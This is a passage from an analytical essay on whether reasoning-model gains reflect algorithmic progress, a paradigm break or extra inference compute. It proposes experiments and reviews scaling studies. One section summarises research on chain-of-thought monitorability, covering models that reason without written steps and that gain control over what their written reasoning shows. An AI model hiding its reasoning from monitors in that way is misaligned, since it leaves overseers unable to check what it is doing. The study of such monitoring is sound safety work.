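Most evidence about the reasoning gain comes from models that differ in several ways at once. o1 had a new kind of training, wrote longer answers than GPT-4o and may have started from a different pretrained model. Experiments that change one of these at a time would show more clearly whether the gain is ordinary algorithmic progress, a paradigm break or the result of more inference compute.

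Each reading needs to be specific enough to be proved wrong. If the gain is ordinary algorithmic progress, reasoning training should multiply the value of training compute by about the same factor at every scale and on most tasks. If it is a paradigm break, the factor should grow with scale, or models should succeed at tasks that 2020 methods couldn't do at any affordable cost. If the gain comes from using more compute at inference, most of it should disappear when models use the same amount of compute per answer.

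| Test | Ordinary algorithmic progress | Paradigm break | Inference spending | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reasoning training on small and large models | Constant multiplier | Multiplier grows with scale | Little gain at equal answer length | In small models |
| Reasoning training on a model built as in 2020 | Works | Fails, even with far more compute | Works only with long answers | No |
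| Forecast using only data up to mid-2024 | Later models land near the forecast | The miss keeps growing | The miss disappears at a fixed cost per task | Partly |
| Equal total cost of training and use | Reasoning model ahead | Ahead by more at larger budgets | Ahead only if people use the model little | Partly |
| No written reasoning | Much of the gain remains | No clear prediction | Most of the gain disappears | Partly |
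| Tasks without verifiers | Speed up as much as other tasks | Stay on the old trend unless skills carry over | Speed up wherever longer thinking helps | Partly |

### The same training on small and large models

Shen and colleagues came closest to running the first test with their chess models. They varied pretraining compute a thousandfold and tried 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more tokens gained more points from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and this gain had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. To check this outside chess, they saved 14 versions of a billion-parameter model between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining on mostly mathematical text. They then gave each version the same reasoning training on about 25,000 problems. Versions with more pretraining improved faster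 and ended with higher scores.

A larger gain in points may not be a larger compute-equivalent gain, though. Suppose reasoning training adds 20 points to a small model's score and 30 to a large model's. If ten times as much pretraining compute would add 20 points to either model, the compute-equivalent gain is 10× for the small model and about 32× for the large one. But if that extra compute would add 30 points to the large model, the gain is 10× for both. Shen and colleagues reported their results in points. They also found that the pattern weakened on easy puzzles, where strong models had little room to improve, so a growing gain might not show up on an easy exam.

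*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* covered a wider range of sizes, using language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. A formula fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. This suggests that the benefit changes smoothly with size, but that model was only a little more than twice as large as the largest one used to fit the formula.

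In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, researchers at Google DeepMind predicted much further ahead, but for agents that play video games. They gave the agents chess-style ratings by comparing their scores on the same game levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 rating points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, and the trend held for runs with 100 times more compute. Average game scores were much harder to extrapolate. The researchers argue against expecting a scaling law for every environment, so success in two games doesn't show that reasoning training will scale predictably on every kind of task.

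It is also hard to tell from such experiments where the gains will stop. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted its results with an S-shaped curve, which has a ceiling, and with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which doesn't. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, but they predict very different results for much larger runs.

These results fit a gain that grows with scale better than they fit a constant multiplier. But Shen and colleagues' largest chess pretraining run used about 300,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and many methods that work in small runs help less than expected in large ones.

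### Could a 2020 model have learned to reason?

Cotra's 2020 training requirement allowed for methods that experts could have developed within two to five years. Researchers could test whether reasoning training was one of those methods by building a model with GPT-3's design, pretraining it only on text from 2020 or earlier, and applying a modern reasoning recipe.

A failure at GPT-3's scale wouldn't count against Cotra, because the experts she imagined had far more compute than OpenAI had in 2020. It would also be unsurprising, since Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped little when it started from weakly pretrained chess models. An experiment that combined 2020 methods with the compute of a later model, such as GPT-4, would be more informative. At the hardware prices Cotra expected for 2025, pretraining would cost about $800,000 at GPT-3's scale and $50 million at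 GPT-4's. Nobody seems to have published either experiment.

A modern pretrained model is a poor substitute, partly because text on the web now includes reasoning written by other models. Microsoft AI (2026) chose not to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1 on text generated by language models and tried to remove such text from the sources it collected. It then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. This suggests that a model can learn to reason without first being trained on the output of earlier reasoning models. But Microsoft also trained it on extra science, maths and code before reinforcement learning, and extended its context window to 256,000 tokens. GPT-3's context window was only 2,048 tokens, which is too short for many chains of reasoning.

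In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), recalls that in mid-2023 the company first saw results that made it confident it could scale up reasoning training. That was three years after Cotra's draft and well within her window. But OpenAI had already released GPT-4 by then, so the date doesn't show whether a model built with 2020 methods would have been good enough.

A successful experiment would show that the recipe works on a 2020-style model, but people could still disagree about whether experts in 2020 would have found it, since whoever runs the experiment already knows the recipe.

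### A forecast frozen in mid-2024

Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves resembles the third test. For its capabilities index, the first fit used only models released up to June 2024, but later fits added newer models, which soon included reasoning models. The average errors therefore don't show how accurate a forecast based only on data up to mid-2024 would have been.

The index scores given earlier allow a crude extrapolation. A line from GPT-3.5's score to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rises about 5 points a year, and the table extends that line.

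| Model | Forecast | Actual score | Miss | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (December 2024) | 132.5 | 142.3 | 10 points | 2 years |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 137 | 154.0 | 17 points | 3.4 years |

If the jump had been a one-off, the miss would have stayed at about 10 points. Its growth counts against a simple one-off jump, though a line through two models is a rough guide. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* predicts that if reinforcement learning is just catching up with pretraining and the speed-up stops soon, the whole episode will move METR's long-run trend forward by less than a year. If the lead on METR's measure kept growing long after the catch-up, that would show that something else was at work.

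However, a forecast based only on dates doesn't really test compute-anchored forecasting. A better test would fit capability to both training compute and release date, using models up to mid-2024, and then predict the capability of later models from their release dates and actual training compute. Any remaining error would have to come from faster algorithmic progress or something the forecast leaves out. Forecasters could then add the compute used for each answer and see how much the error shrinks. This would require compute figures that companies don't publish.

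### Counting training and use together

A fair comparison of reasoning and ordinary models would include everything a developer spends:

**Total compute = training compute + number of answers × compute per answer**

Suppose a reasoning model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer. An ordinary model that performs equally well takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but only 2 × 10¹⁵ per answer. The reasoning model uses less compute in total until each model has given 5 billion answers. A chatbot with a billion users would reach that point after five questions per user, whereas a company using the model for a few research projects might never reach it.

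Which approach is better at equal total compute therefore depends on how many answers the model produces. For forecasting when somebody could first build a transformative model, the low-use case matters most, and reasoning training seems to save compute in that case. For forecasting when such a model could transform the whole economy, the high-use case matters more, and inference compute could outweigh the saving. An experiment should report results for many different numbers of answers.

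Existing experiments each leave out part of the compute. Boizard and colleagues counted fine-tuning and inference but not pretraining, while Shen and colleagues divided a fixed budget between stages of training but didn't count use of the model after training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one, but uses more inference compute. This confirms that model size and longer reasoning can substitute for each other, but doesn't show which takes less compute overall.

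### Answers without written reasoning

Researchers can also make a model answer without writing any intermediate steps. If reasoning training improves a model generally, as a larger pretraining run would, much of the gain should remain.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues studied whether people will still be able to monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning. They examined how different parts of training affect models' ability to solve problems without written steps and to control what appears in their written reasoning. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without written steps, and some changes to their architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they wrote.

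Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, so lower perplexity means better pretraining.

The study suggests that unwritten reasoning depends heavily on pretraining, while reasoning training mainly helps models use written steps. This favours the inference-spending view over the general-multiplier view, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from reinforcement learning. The clearest comparison would test the same model, without written reasoning, immediately before and after reinforcement learning.

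Unwritten reasoning can also use compute that isn't reflected in the token count. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs the same layers repeatedly. Such a model can do more computation before it writes anything. Researchers should therefore hold compute per answer fixed, not just the number of written tokens.

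Pretraining loss provides another check because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, but their losses were close. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the old pace of 5 points a year, that difference would have taken more than four years.

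A forecaster who watched only pretraining would have missed most of the improvement. This supports critics who say Cotra's framework needs another input, though it doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer answers.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Broad capability measures show no matching acceleration. To explain the gap, METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, according to a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If they are right, comparing models at only one answer length could be misleading.

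Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and it may not have corrected the loss figures for this. The test set is also small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* avoided some of these problems by directly measuring the perplexity of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on code, web text and other writing. At equal perplexity, Epoch's capability score rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the best models' progress (95% interval 35% to 75%) therefore seems to have come from something other than better pretraining.

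All 19 were already reasoning models, so this isn't just the one-time benefit of introducing reasoning. But the half that didn't come from pretraining could include longer answers and distillation from stronger models, so it can't all count as more efficient training.

### Tasks without automatic checks

If reasoning training multiplies compute by the same factor on every task, progress on essays and research plans should have sped up along with progress on maths and code. If the gain depends on verifiers, progress on essays and research plans should have stayed closer to the old trend.

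WeirdML is the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, and a computer can score its tasks. The result suggests that automatic scoring isn't enough to produce a speed-up, but it doesn't settle the disagreement because it provides little information about work that can't be scored this way.

Experiments on whether skills carry over to other tasks are more relevant. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) summarises two of them. One found that skills carried over from maths to other fields better with reinforcement learning than with training to imitate worked solutions. The other found that skills carried over unevenly and that rarer tasks needed their own training data. Both findings are evidence against using a single multiplier for all tasks, but neither experiment measured whether progress on unverifiable work sped up after 2024.

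To measure that, researchers could give the same open-ended assignments to models from 2022 to 2026 and have experts compare pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They could turn the experts' choices into ratings and check whether the trend changes in 2024. They would also need to limit the length of answers, since judges might prefer longer ones and mistake the use of more compute for better work.

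### Disputes over a word and missing numbers

Some of these tests could produce a clear result without settling the dispute. Suppose the gain grows from 10× in small models to 100× in large ones. Critics would call that a paradigm break, while defenders could reply that the transformer's advantage also grew with scale and that everyone counts the transformer as algorithmic progress. Both could put the same growing gain into Cotra's calculation and get the same date. If an experiment on a 2020-style model succeeded, the two sides could similarly dispute whether a method with old ingredients is new.

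One way to test whether a disagreement is only about terminology is to ask both sides, before the experiment, how each possible result would change their forecasts. If both sides give the same dates for each result, the experiment can't separate their views, though it may still be useful for forecasting.

Other tests can't be run because companies don't publish how much compute they use after pretraining. Epoch AI says this means that even studies of algorithmic progress that include some reasoning models may mostly reflect pretraining. Past releases also can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold using the techniques of the time. Finding out would require an experiment at that scale, which few organisations could afford.

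Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss figures shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's loss curve. These disclosures help outsiders assess pretraining, but outsiders still lack comparable figures for reinforcement learning.

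A company could provide much of the missing data without revealing the size of its training runs. It could publish the ratio of each model's pretraining compute to its predecessor's, and reinforcement learning compute as a share of pretraining compute. If it also published each model's scores before and after reinforcement learning at several answer lengths, outsiders could estimate whether the gain from that training grows at the largest scales and how much of it depends on longer answers.
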